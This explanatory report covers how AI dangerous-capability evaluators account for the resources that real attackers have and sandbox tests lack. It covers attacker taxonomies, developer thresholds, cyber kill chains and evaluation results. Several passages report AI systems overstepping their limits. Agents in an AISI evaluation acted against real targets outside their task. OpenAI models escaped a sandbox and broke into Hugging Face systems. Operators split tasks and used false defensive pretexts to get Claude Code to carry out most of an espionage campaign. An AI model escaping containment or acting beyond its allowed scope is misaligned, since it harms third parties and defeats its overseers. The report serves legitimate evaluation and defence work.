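# How evaluators account for the resources attackers have and sandbox tests lack

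## What a sandbox test measures and what it leaves out

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. The results affect what a developer may release and with what protections. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the twelve developers that had published safety policies by April 2026. Nearly all the policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards, for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

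Evaluators usually run the computer-based tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which the model should not be able to reach real systems. The sandbox is closed for safety, but this also changes what the test measures. A criminal group or a state using the same model would bring its own resources, such as code that exploits known software flaws, servers, data, money, laboratories and staff. It would also face obstacles that the sandbox lacks, such as a security team watching the network or a supplier who refuses an order. A sandbox score therefore describes the model under one set of conditions, and someone has to work out what it implies under others.

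### The main forms of test

The cheapest form is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions that evaluators can mark automatically. PhD-level virologists wrote the 322 questions of one such benchmark, VCT, which covers the know-how that people need in a virology laboratory. Benchmarks wear out. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains, a model may have met the answers in its training data, and once the best models score near the top a benchmark can no longer tell them apart. (The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers.)

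In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model acts as an agent that can run commands. It attacks a small target inside an isolated environment and succeeds when it retrieves a hidden piece of text called the "flag". Unlike many real intruders, the agent knows exactly what it is looking for.

A cyber range is a whole simulated network on which evaluators can try out attacks safely. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the institute's range "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and an attack of 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

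In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe the model for dangerous help. Their flexible judgement can turn up things nobody thought to put in a benchmark. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that the specialists tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, and that they rarely compare the model's help with what a motivated person could manage using an ordinary web search.

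Uplift studies supply that comparison. Uplift is the improvement a model gives an actor over what that actor could do without it. An uplift study measures it by giving one group the model and another group only other resources, usually the internet, and comparing how well they do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), explain that many tasks do not divide neatly into human and machine parts, so only a test of the two together gives a directly meaningful result. The studies range from computer-based tasks to full laboratory work, which is the most informative and most expensive kind.

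All these results depend on elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. They can rewrite the prompts, connect the model to hacking tools, train it further on relevant material, or build a "scaffold", software that helps it plan and act over many steps. Developers follow no common standard for elicitation, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that this makes it hard to compare one company's results with another's. Evaluators also choose how many tries the model gets. They may count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts, or once in a hundred, and Zhang asks which better reflects the time and money an actual attacker could sustain. Several developers say they want to match the attacker. Under its policy, OpenAI aims for the high end of the elicitation it expects from people trying to misuse the model. Zhang objects that nobody can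 check such an aim until the developer has said who the attacker is.

The task in a test also differs from the harm that worries people. Evaluators cannot make a weapon to see whether a model helps, so they use stand-ins. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft lists several, from close matches (an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system) through safe proxies (laboratory work on a harmless agent with similar properties) and single steps of a longer task, down to tasks that are merely easier than the harmful one. The draft treats failure on a stand-in as informative, because a model that cannot manage one hard step will probably not manage the whole sequence. This reasoning is sound for a model working alone but weaker for a model used by a group, because a group with its own specialist for the hard step doesn't need the model there. According to the draft, harm often comes at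 the end of a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier.

### What the attacker brings

Economists use the term "complementary assets" for the other things an idea needs before it is useful. In a 1986 article, "Profiting from Technological Innovation", David Teece tried to explain why firms that invent something so often lose the market to firms that copy it. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the article, begins with the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner, then the greatest advance in radiology since X-rays. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Part of Teece's explanation is that technical know-how almost never earns money by itself. A firm has to combine it with complementary assets such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales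 service.

Some assets are generic. For example, a factory that makes running shoes can use mostly general-purpose equipment. Others are specialised, like the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine. The difference matters because anyone can rent or buy a generic asset, whereas a specialised one takes time and commitment to build. Teece also separates knowledge that people can write down from tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to pass on without demonstrating it.

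Applied to misuse, the term "complementary assets" means whatever an attacker needs besides the model: tools, infrastructure, data, money, materials, skills and staff. The parallel is loose in one respect, since Teece wanted to know who profits from an invention and an evaluator wants to know who can finish an attack. Still, the know-how a model can supply is seldom enough to carry out an attack, just as know-how is seldom enough to profit from an invention.

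Evaluators mostly use other words for this. The Frontier Model Forum uses "prerequisites" for the tools, skills and resources a successful attack requires, and "bottlenecks" for the steps that present the greatest obstacles. Zhang refers to the "attributes" of the threat actor, meaning the person, group or state that might use a model to cause harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses "barriers", which it sorts into technical, operational and motivational ones. These terms are close in meaning but not synonyms. Prerequisites and attributes describe what an attacker needs or has, while a bottleneck is a step or resource whose lack stops the attack. Motivational barriers, such as an attacker's fear of being traced, are not assets, but they also prevent attacks, and a sandbox doesn't reproduce them.

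### Errors in both directions

A sandbox score understates the risk when real attackers have resources that the test withholds, such as internet access. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had given agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real targets outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. This was reasonable, but the tighter controls leave the tested agent with less freedom than a criminal's agent would have.

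Evaluators also limit computing by setting a token budget, the amount of text that a model may read and write in one run. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports results on short cyber tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, and says that this setup understates what the models can do. The institute keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for the measure to work. On its ranges, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would keep improving beyond that. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so many attackers could afford to exceed the evaluator's limit.

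Conversely, a test can overstate what an attacker could do if it omits obstacles that the attacker would meet. The same ranges simulate small, undefended networks, and the attack begins after the intruder has got in. The model is also not penalised for setting off alarms. When a model first completed one of its ranges, in April 2026, the AI Security Institute concluded only that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems to which it already had access. Harder ranges have since added some of the missing obstacles, but not all. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, beat a network with stronger security controls in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching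 that network either. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) think that relevant tests will now probably need live defenders. They add that such tests cost much more to build and that the result will depend on how good the defenders are.

In biology, the obstacles that sandbox tests leave out are physical. A test that grades only a written plan doesn't measure whether someone has the materials, equipment and tacit skill to carry it out. In one study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial in an actual laboratory, with models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task.

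A single score can contain both errors. On a range with a token limit and no defenders, the limit makes the model look weaker than it would be with a generous budget, and the lack of defenders makes it look stronger than it would be against a company that monitors its network. Evaluators have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Correcting only one may even make the estimate worse. If evaluators raise the token budget but leave the network undefended, the score goes up and the missing defenders matter more.

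David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", a remark that Zhang quotes. Krueger is right that tests cannot show safety, because an attacker may always have something that the evaluator left out. His claim that they can show danger needs a qualification. A high score shows a real ability, but whether that ability is dangerous depends on the obstacles to causing harm with it.

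Evaluators can't exactly reproduce an attacker's situation. They may lack the time, infrastructure or rare expertise that a malicious group has, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges, and faithfully imitating some attacks would itself be dangerous or unethical. If an attacker could put more effort or resources into the model than the evaluator did, the institute advises evaluators to account for that gap when interpreting the result.

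### Ladders and gates

The size of the gap depends on who is using the model. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, August 2026) illustrates this with gates and ladders. A gate is the point beyond which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how harmful it would be. A ladder is the actor's stock of resources and expertise. Nearly every actor already has some rungs, and a model adds others by writing code, drawing up plans or working out why something failed, so what matters is how far the ladder still falls short of the gate's height.

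Suppose a model can give expert-level advice on a difficult piece of laboratory science. A novice learns a lot from it but may still be far from succeeding, with no laboratory, materials or practical skill. A trained expert learns less, since much of the advice is familiar, but may have needed only a little help. An organisation with money, staff and a working laboratory can use the advice straight away. A state may have its own specialists and need the model least, or it may find that the model speeds up an existing programme. CSIS makes this last point about nuclear weapons, arguing that a model cannot provide enriched uranium but might ease the technical work of a state that has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

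A model may help a novice more than an expert, yet only the expert may end up able to carry out a serious attack. Developers' cyber thresholds focus on novices. The Frontier Model Forum found that these thresholds generally do not cover how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, although those groups may be able to do the greatest harm.

The ladder analogy is imperfect because the resources an attack requires often can't replace one another. Someone who has all the knowledge and none of the materials is stuck. The division between what the actor supplies and what the model supplies can also change. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation, which had been given neither an exploit nor internet access, had escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face,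 another AI company. In cyber operations, at least, a sufficiently able model can acquire some of what an attacker would otherwise have to supply, whereas the physical obstacles in biology and nuclear technology remain much firmer.

To connect a score with real attackers, an evaluator has to describe the attacker and the resources it already has, model the attack step by step, and choose which of those resources to include in the test. The evaluator then has to measure how much people gain from using the AI model, estimate the risk outside the sandbox, and report the result along with what was not tested.

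## Describing the attacker and the resources it already has

Before designing a test, an evaluator has to decide who the attacker is and what resources it already has. Uplift is a difference, so its size depends on where the attacker starts. If one company assumes a biology student and another assumes a funded team of microbiologists, nobody can sensibly compare their results, even if both say they are measuring biological risk. Zhang likens this to measuring from different zero points.

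Developers' safety policies seldom describe the attacker in enough detail to establish what resources it starts with. One of the fullest descriptions in the twelve policies Zhang surveyed comes from Magic, an AI coding company, which refers to a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other developers use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all.

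### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang's remedy is a taxonomy of attackers, submitted as a master's project at Tsinghua University in June 2026. It has six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The evaluator picks a tier for each attribute, or a range of tiers where there is real doubt, and commits to this profile before testing.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: writes prompts in existing interfaces. Intermediate: runs its own copy of a model. Advanced: builds software and workflows around models. Expert: alters a model's weights. Pioneer: does what the field thought impossible. |
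| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed: lacks relevant knowledge. Aware: knows the concepts and can follow protocols. Educated: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach. Skilled: works and solves problems independently. Authoritative: has intuitive mastery. |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one person or a cluster of two to four. Group: about 4 to 12 people with an informal leader. Specialized: 12 to 30 people with defined roles. Structured: 30 to 100 people under central command. Institutional: 100 or more people, with formal ways of keeping knowledge. |
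| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources. Privileged: restricted or institutional access. Dedicated: its own purpose-built infrastructure. Extensive: large, lasting facilities. |
| Financial capacity | Minimal: under $1,000. Low: $1,000 to $50,000. Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million. High: $1 million to $10 million. Substantial: over $10 million. |
| Time horizon | Impulsive: under a day. Expedient: a day to a week. Deliberate: a week to a month. Sustained: one to six months. Enduring: over six months. |

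Technical sophistication means skill with AI models, separate from skill with weapons or hacking. An Expert, for example, can alter a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Zhang wants the elicitation in a test to match the attacker's tier. Evaluators might only try different prompts to represent a Basic attacker, but also train the model further and give it a scaffold to represent an Expert. They should record this match in advance, so that the attacker they declared determines the elicitation.

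Prior domain knowledge is what the attacker knows about biology, hacking or another relevant field without the model's help. Zhang suggests that evaluators supply, as hints, any steps of a task that the attacker could already manage. Otherwise the model may fail at a step the attacker would never have asked it to do, and the test will understate the risk from a group that has its own specialist.

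The tiers of organisational capacity come largely from Joshua Kilberg's study of how terrorist groups organise themselves, which covered 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. A bigger organisation can divide the work, recover from failures and pass on what it has learned. One person working with a model for one session can't do any of this, so Zhang recommends that tests of larger groups run over several sessions and give participants different roles.

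Zhang separates infrastructure, which the attacker already controls, from money, which it could use to get more. The infrastructure tiers also distinguish using someone else's facilities from owning them. A group with its own laboratory, unlike a researcher using a university's, doesn't depend on access that someone else can withdraw. Every test environment implies some level of infrastructure through the software or equipment it provides, and Zhang asks evaluators to say which tier that is and why.

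Zhang advises evaluators to match a test's budget to the attacker they have in mind, because spending too little may systematically understate what a well-funded attacker could do. Even an attacker with $1,000 could pay for about eleven full-length runs on the AI Security Institute's ranges.

The time tiers rest on weaker evidence. Zhang used 272 American terrorism cases, of which about 5% involved less than a day of planning and a fifth were planned within ten days. Zhang also used figures from the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them. Planning an attack and staying undetected in a network are different phases, as Zhang acknowledges, so the tiers are only rough guides. Zhang advises test designers to consider how participants spend their time as well as how much they get, because people need a while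 to learn an unfamiliar test environment, and a short study may end before they are working at full speed.

Zhang gives two examples of complete profiles. In the first, a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology works alone for several months with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. This person already has much of the necessary knowledge, so Zhang would test whether the model helps with planning and would recruit participants with real expertise. The second is a criminal group of five with moderate funds and up to a week to work. They know little about their targets, so Zhang would test whether the model speeds up their research and lets them use methods that would normally require more expertise. Describing both attackers only as "moderately capable" would leave out the reasons for testing the model differently in each case.

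The examples also show that the tiers are hard to apply. Zhang says the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces but puts them in the Intermediate tier, which is for people who run their own models. The criminal group rents its infrastructure, yet Zhang puts it in the Dedicated tier, which is for attackers who own and control theirs. If Zhang has trouble placing two invented attackers, different companies may well disagree about more realistic ones. Zhang checked the taxonomy against published criteria for a good classification but did not test it with evaluators.

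The profile also leaves out motivation. Its six attributes cover an attacker's means but not its aims or the risks it will accept. Two groups with identical resources would get the same profile even if fear of being caught would stop only one of them.

### RAND's five tiers

An older scale combines most of these attributes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) developed it to help AI companies protect their models from theft, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses it for protecting the techniques behind the models. Each tier describes the most that an operation of that kind might have.

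| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major cyber attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but sensitive access |
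| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The tiers classify operations, so the same organisation can appear in more than one tier. For instance, a capable hacking group belongs in the second tier when it carries out an untargeted attack.

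Zhang drew on RAND's work, and the two sets of budgets are similar. The main difference is that money, staff, time and infrastructure all increase together on RAND's scale, while Zhang's attributes can vary separately. Separate attributes suit attackers such as a small cell of extremists with little money but plenty of knowledge and patience. RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification and advises readers to adjust it to the attackers they expect.

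The scale's original purpose is evident in its third tier, which includes both a ten-person criminal syndicate and a disgruntled employee because a company would need a similar investment to defend against either. This grouping makes sense for planning security but less sense for measuring uplift, since an insider who already has access and a syndicate that still has to break in may want quite different help from a model.

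The budgets of the most capable attackers also need careful interpretation. RAND points out that a state can reuse hacking tools it has already built, so each further attack costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. Two attackers with $10 million each to spend on an operation could still be very unequal, because one already has the complementary assets that the other has to buy.

Researchers have nevertheless applied RAND's tiers for model theft to misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them to define the attackers in several of its nine risk models. One attacker is an amateur with up to $1,000 who tricks people by email, and others are criminal groups of about ten people with around $1 million. The tiers fit cyber misuse fairly well because stealing a model is often itself a cyber attack. They would fit biological weapons less well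 because RAND's definitions don't cover laboratories, materials or scientific training.

The person who steals a model may also be different from the person who misuses it. Google DeepMind, in a passage that Zhang quotes, argues that the people likely to gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a threat of theft at the level of RAND's third tier. An evaluator who used the attacker described in the company's security plan to test for misuse would therefore be studying the wrong people.

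### The attackers in developers' thresholds

A capability threshold usually implies an attacker, even if the developer has never written a profile of one. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' thresholds for cyber attacks as of January 2026, and the attackers they imply differ a good deal.

A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it gives "a moderately skilled actor" material uplift in discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. Such an actor might have an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. In Zhang's terms, Amazon specifies the attacker's prior knowledge but doesn't specify the other five attributes, which include budget.

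Microsoft defines four levels, and the attacker changes as the levels rise. At the Medium level, the model helps a low-skilled person with simple attacks such as phishing. At the High level, it helps someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks. At the Critical level, it either gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities or enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to use new strategies against hardened targets.

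OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model can do and how well the target is protected, but not the attacker's skill. A model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate complete operations against reasonably hardened targets. It can reach the Critical level by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. These thresholds imply that the attacker could be almost anyone with access to the model, though money for computing might still matter. OpenAI's biological and chemical thresholds do describe the attacker, referring to "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background.

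Because of these differences, a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. For example, a model that greatly helped expert teams but gave an undergraduate little help might reach Microsoft's Critical level but stay below Amazon's threshold.

Zhang's survey lists the same versions of these three companies' policies as current on 21 April 2026: Amazon's and Microsoft's from February 2025, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April 2025. OpenAI was still applying its framework on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Anthropic and Meta both issued new versions of their policies in April 2026. Meta's now includes a comparison with what teams of human experts would need a month or more to find.

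The Forum acknowledges that cyber thresholds generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, though Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception. The Forum suggests leaving them out because they may get less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms. The first reason is plausible for a team that already has the relevant skills. The second may apply to some states but hardly applies to a criminal syndicate.

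Policies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons more often mention capable groups. Anthropic refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Meta to a well-resourced group of highly skilled people.

### Placing a published study on the taxonomy

Amazon's researchers have described an attacker in much more detail than the company's policy does. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model helped people write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants received a roughly one-page profile of the attacker's life, radicalisation and motives. The attacker was a lone extremist with $7,500 in three of the four scenarios and a black-market smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear one.

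In Zhang's taxonomy, the lone extremist is Siloed and has Low financial capacity, while the smuggler has Moderate financial capacity. The extremist's prior knowledge is probably at the Aware tier, judging by the people Gupta and colleagues recruited. Participants in the biological scenario, for example, needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject.

The attacker's time horizon is less obvious, but it is Deliberate or Sustained, because the researchers told the experts who graded the plans that a real adversary might have weeks or months. Participants had only six hours to write a plan, and some had another four hours on a second day to revise it. The researchers partly compensated for this difference by telling graders not to penalise a brief plan if its author could evidently have added the detail with more time.

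Gupta and colleagues describe their extremist attacker in unusual detail, but they leave out two of Zhang's six attributes. They don't specify the attacker's technical sophistication, though they tried to balance participants' varying experience with language models across the groups. They also don't say what infrastructure the attacker starts with, though participants had to plan how to obtain equipment and materials.

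The study found material uplift only in the radiological scenario, with a model that Amazon had not yet released and later added protections to. This finding applies to people with little training acting for an attacker with little money, and doesn't show how much the same model would have helped a funded team with a laboratory.

### Novices or capable groups

Gupta and colleagues argue for choosing attackers with a little training, because people with none could not carry out the model's instructions and people with a lot could already plan an attack without the model. Most safety policies require deciding whether a model enables people who otherwise could not pose a credible threat, and a test of experts would not inform that decision.

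They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured effect by mixing existing skill with the model's help. This argument is weak for a controlled study, because if the groups with and without the model both include experts, existing skill raises the scores in both and the comparison removes it. Experts might even show a smaller effect, since their plans would have less room to improve.

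A better reason to concentrate on novices is that there are so many of them. The Frontier Model Forum raises the possibility that a model could help a whole population of novice attackers and give them an advantage over defenders, even if no single novice became especially dangerous. Novices are also easier to study. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that few people have the expertise to assess chemical or biological weapons and that some of the information is closely guarded. A company may therefore be unable to find people who can play the part of a capable group.

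The reason to include capable groups is that they may need only a little help to do enormous harm. In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Tests with novices could not have shown whether the model would help such programs.

The spending records behind Zhang's financial tiers give some support to each side. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, so attackers with small budgets are common, although a cheap plot isn't necessarily the work of a novice. But an evaluator who planned only for the typical attacker would miss the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost roughly $900,000 in today's money. The evaluator would also miss Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group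 that spent about $69 million on its sarin programme and carried out the 1995 sarin attack.

Developers therefore have good reason to include both novices and capable groups in their threat models, even if they can test novices more often. Where testing a capable group is impractical, they should not treat a finding of no uplift among novices as evidence about that group. Zhang suggests using doctoral or postdoctoral researchers as participants when the attacker has scientific training, which would at least cover part of the range of attackers between a student and a state.

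The choice of which attacker to consider matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add safeguards later if it considered the wrong attacker. Once a company releases the weights, it can't take them back or control who combines them with money, staff or a laboratory. Yet according to Zhang, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little about the attackers they worry about.

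## Building a threat model for cyber attacks

A threat model describes who is attacking, what resources they have, what steps they would take and what they want to achieve. Evaluators use it to find where in an attack those resources would run out, which a profile of the attacker doesn't show. They divide the attack into stages, identify which stage or missing resource would stop this attacker, and then test whether an AI model could get the attacker past it. For example, a model that writes convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, would be little help to a group that already writes them well but gets stuck once it is inside a network.

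### Stages and techniques

Security teams divided attacks into stages before anyone tested whether language models could hack. The best-known division is defence company Lockheed Martin's kill chain, which has seven stages. The attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file or program (weaponisation) and gets it to the target (delivery). The attacker then uses a flaw to gain access (exploitation), plants software that keeps the access open (installation) and sets up a channel for sending that software instructions (command and control). The attacker carries out its goal, such as stealing files or shutting down machines, only in the last stage (actions on objectives).

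An attacker has to complete every stage of the chain, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking a single stage. For the same reason, help from AI matters most at the stage where the attacker would otherwise fail.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. It sorts the observed behaviour of attackers into tactics, which are goals such as gaining initial access, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals, such as emailing a malicious attachment. Evaluators can use the kill chain to see the order of an attack and ATT&CK to check which methods their tests have missed.

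### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used the kill chain and ATT&CK to decide what to test. They argue that complex attacks have been limited to well-resourced groups by expenses such as the months an expert can need to find an unknown software flaw. The main danger, in their view, is that AI will make such stages cheap. To track this change, the Google DeepMind team proposes following the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by following the price of a basket of typical goods.

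To fill the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with records of past break-ins. The examples range from modest tasks, such as looking up publicly known flaws, to automating the theft of data from compromised email accounts. One main source was known hacking groups' use of Gemini, Google's own model, so established groups are probably better represented in the collection than newcomers.

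The researchers kept patterns of attack that are common, do serious damage and stand to benefit from AI. They ended up with seven:

- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's input fields to reach its database
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker
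- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious scripts in web pages

Next, the researchers looked for bottlenecks in 13 major attacks, including the Stuxnet attack of 2010, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020. Ten offensive security experts from Google estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage of each attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

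| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

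Weaponisation was the most common bottleneck, and its average cost is about five months of one expert's pay. The last stage has a higher average cost, $525,000, mostly because of SolarWinds. Without that case, the average is $16,500. The estimates for six of the attacks are weakly supported, since they come from one expert, with comments from a colleague.

Using the same hypothetical expert throughout makes the 13 attacks comparable, but the table therefore shows what is expensive for a skilled attacker, which isn't necessarily what stops an unskilled one. Exploitation costs the Google expert an average of $19,300 worth of time, whereas a novice might never manage it, however much they spent. A criminal working unpaid on their own attack needs skill and months of time for weaponisation, but not $206,700. An evaluator who has profiled a different attacker would therefore have to ask the experts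 again with that attacker in mind.

The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that designs security evaluations. Pattern Labs had kept the challenges private, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. The challenges covered finding and exploiting flaws, evading detection and attacking simulated networks. The model could run up to 30 commands on each.

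The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on staying undetected, 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying slight variations on a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not enable breakthrough attacks, and that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They also noted that most existing tests concentrated on exploitation and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a network.

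The team had proposed measuring the time a model saves and combining such measures into a "cost differential score", but it published solve rates and a map of the stages where AI might reduce costs. Solving 30% of malware challenges doesn't make malware 30% cheaper, so estimating the attacker's costs from the solve rates still took judgement.

The scores are now outdated, since the newest models can beat whole simulated networks. Gemini did worst at exploitation, which criminals now use AI to carry out against real targets. The method is still useful, because evaluators can run new models against a basket of attacks as long as they keep the basket up to date.

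### Which capabilities are critical

A threat model usually involves many skills, and evaluators can't test them all equally well. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs advise evaluators to concentrate on the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker's ability to cause harm. They distinguish three kinds: those that remove a bottleneck, those that handle the hardest part of the work, and those that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

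A capability may belong to more than one of these kinds, but it can also belong to only one. A state that employs excellent exploit developers has no bottleneck in exploit development, although a model could still take over some of the hardest work. A criminal who can already break into one badly protected company needs only more labour, not new skill, to break into hundreds.

Gekker and colleagues illustrate the choice with a hypothetical decision-maker who must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The decision-maker worries that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power network, but cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure in its own jurisdiction. These limits rule out some scenarios. For instance, if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, evaluators don't need to design a test around one.

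The decision-maker then narrows the threat model to insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure operators. These attackers can already program, so a model that programs well gives them nothing critical. They also know something about the infrastructure and would probably act from inside its network, so they need little help researching the target from outside. They lack the ability to carry out a cyber attack, so the example concentrates on lateral movement, which means getting from one computer on a network to other, more important ones. A possible danger threshold is the system's ability to write malicious code and move through the network with a high probability of evading standard security software.

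For an outsider with the same lack of security training, reconnaissance could matter a great deal. A single score for "cyber capability" would hide this difference, since a model might be strong at reconnaissance and weak at lateral movement. The shortcut relies on the insider having the skills that the evaluator leaves out. Someone who maintains one system may know little about the rest of the network, and if the evaluator assumes they know it, the test won't measure the model's help with it. Gekker and colleagues present their advice as practitioners' experience and say experiments to validate it would be useful.

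### The espionage campaign of 2025

Observed attacks show how attackers divide the work between people and models. One of the most detailed accounts is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, to try to break into the systems of roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

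Human operators chose the targets and built the software framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to several instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be doing defensive testing for security firms.

Claude then did most of the hands-on work. It mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept records that let the operators resume the work or hand it over. People stepped in to approve the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

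Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

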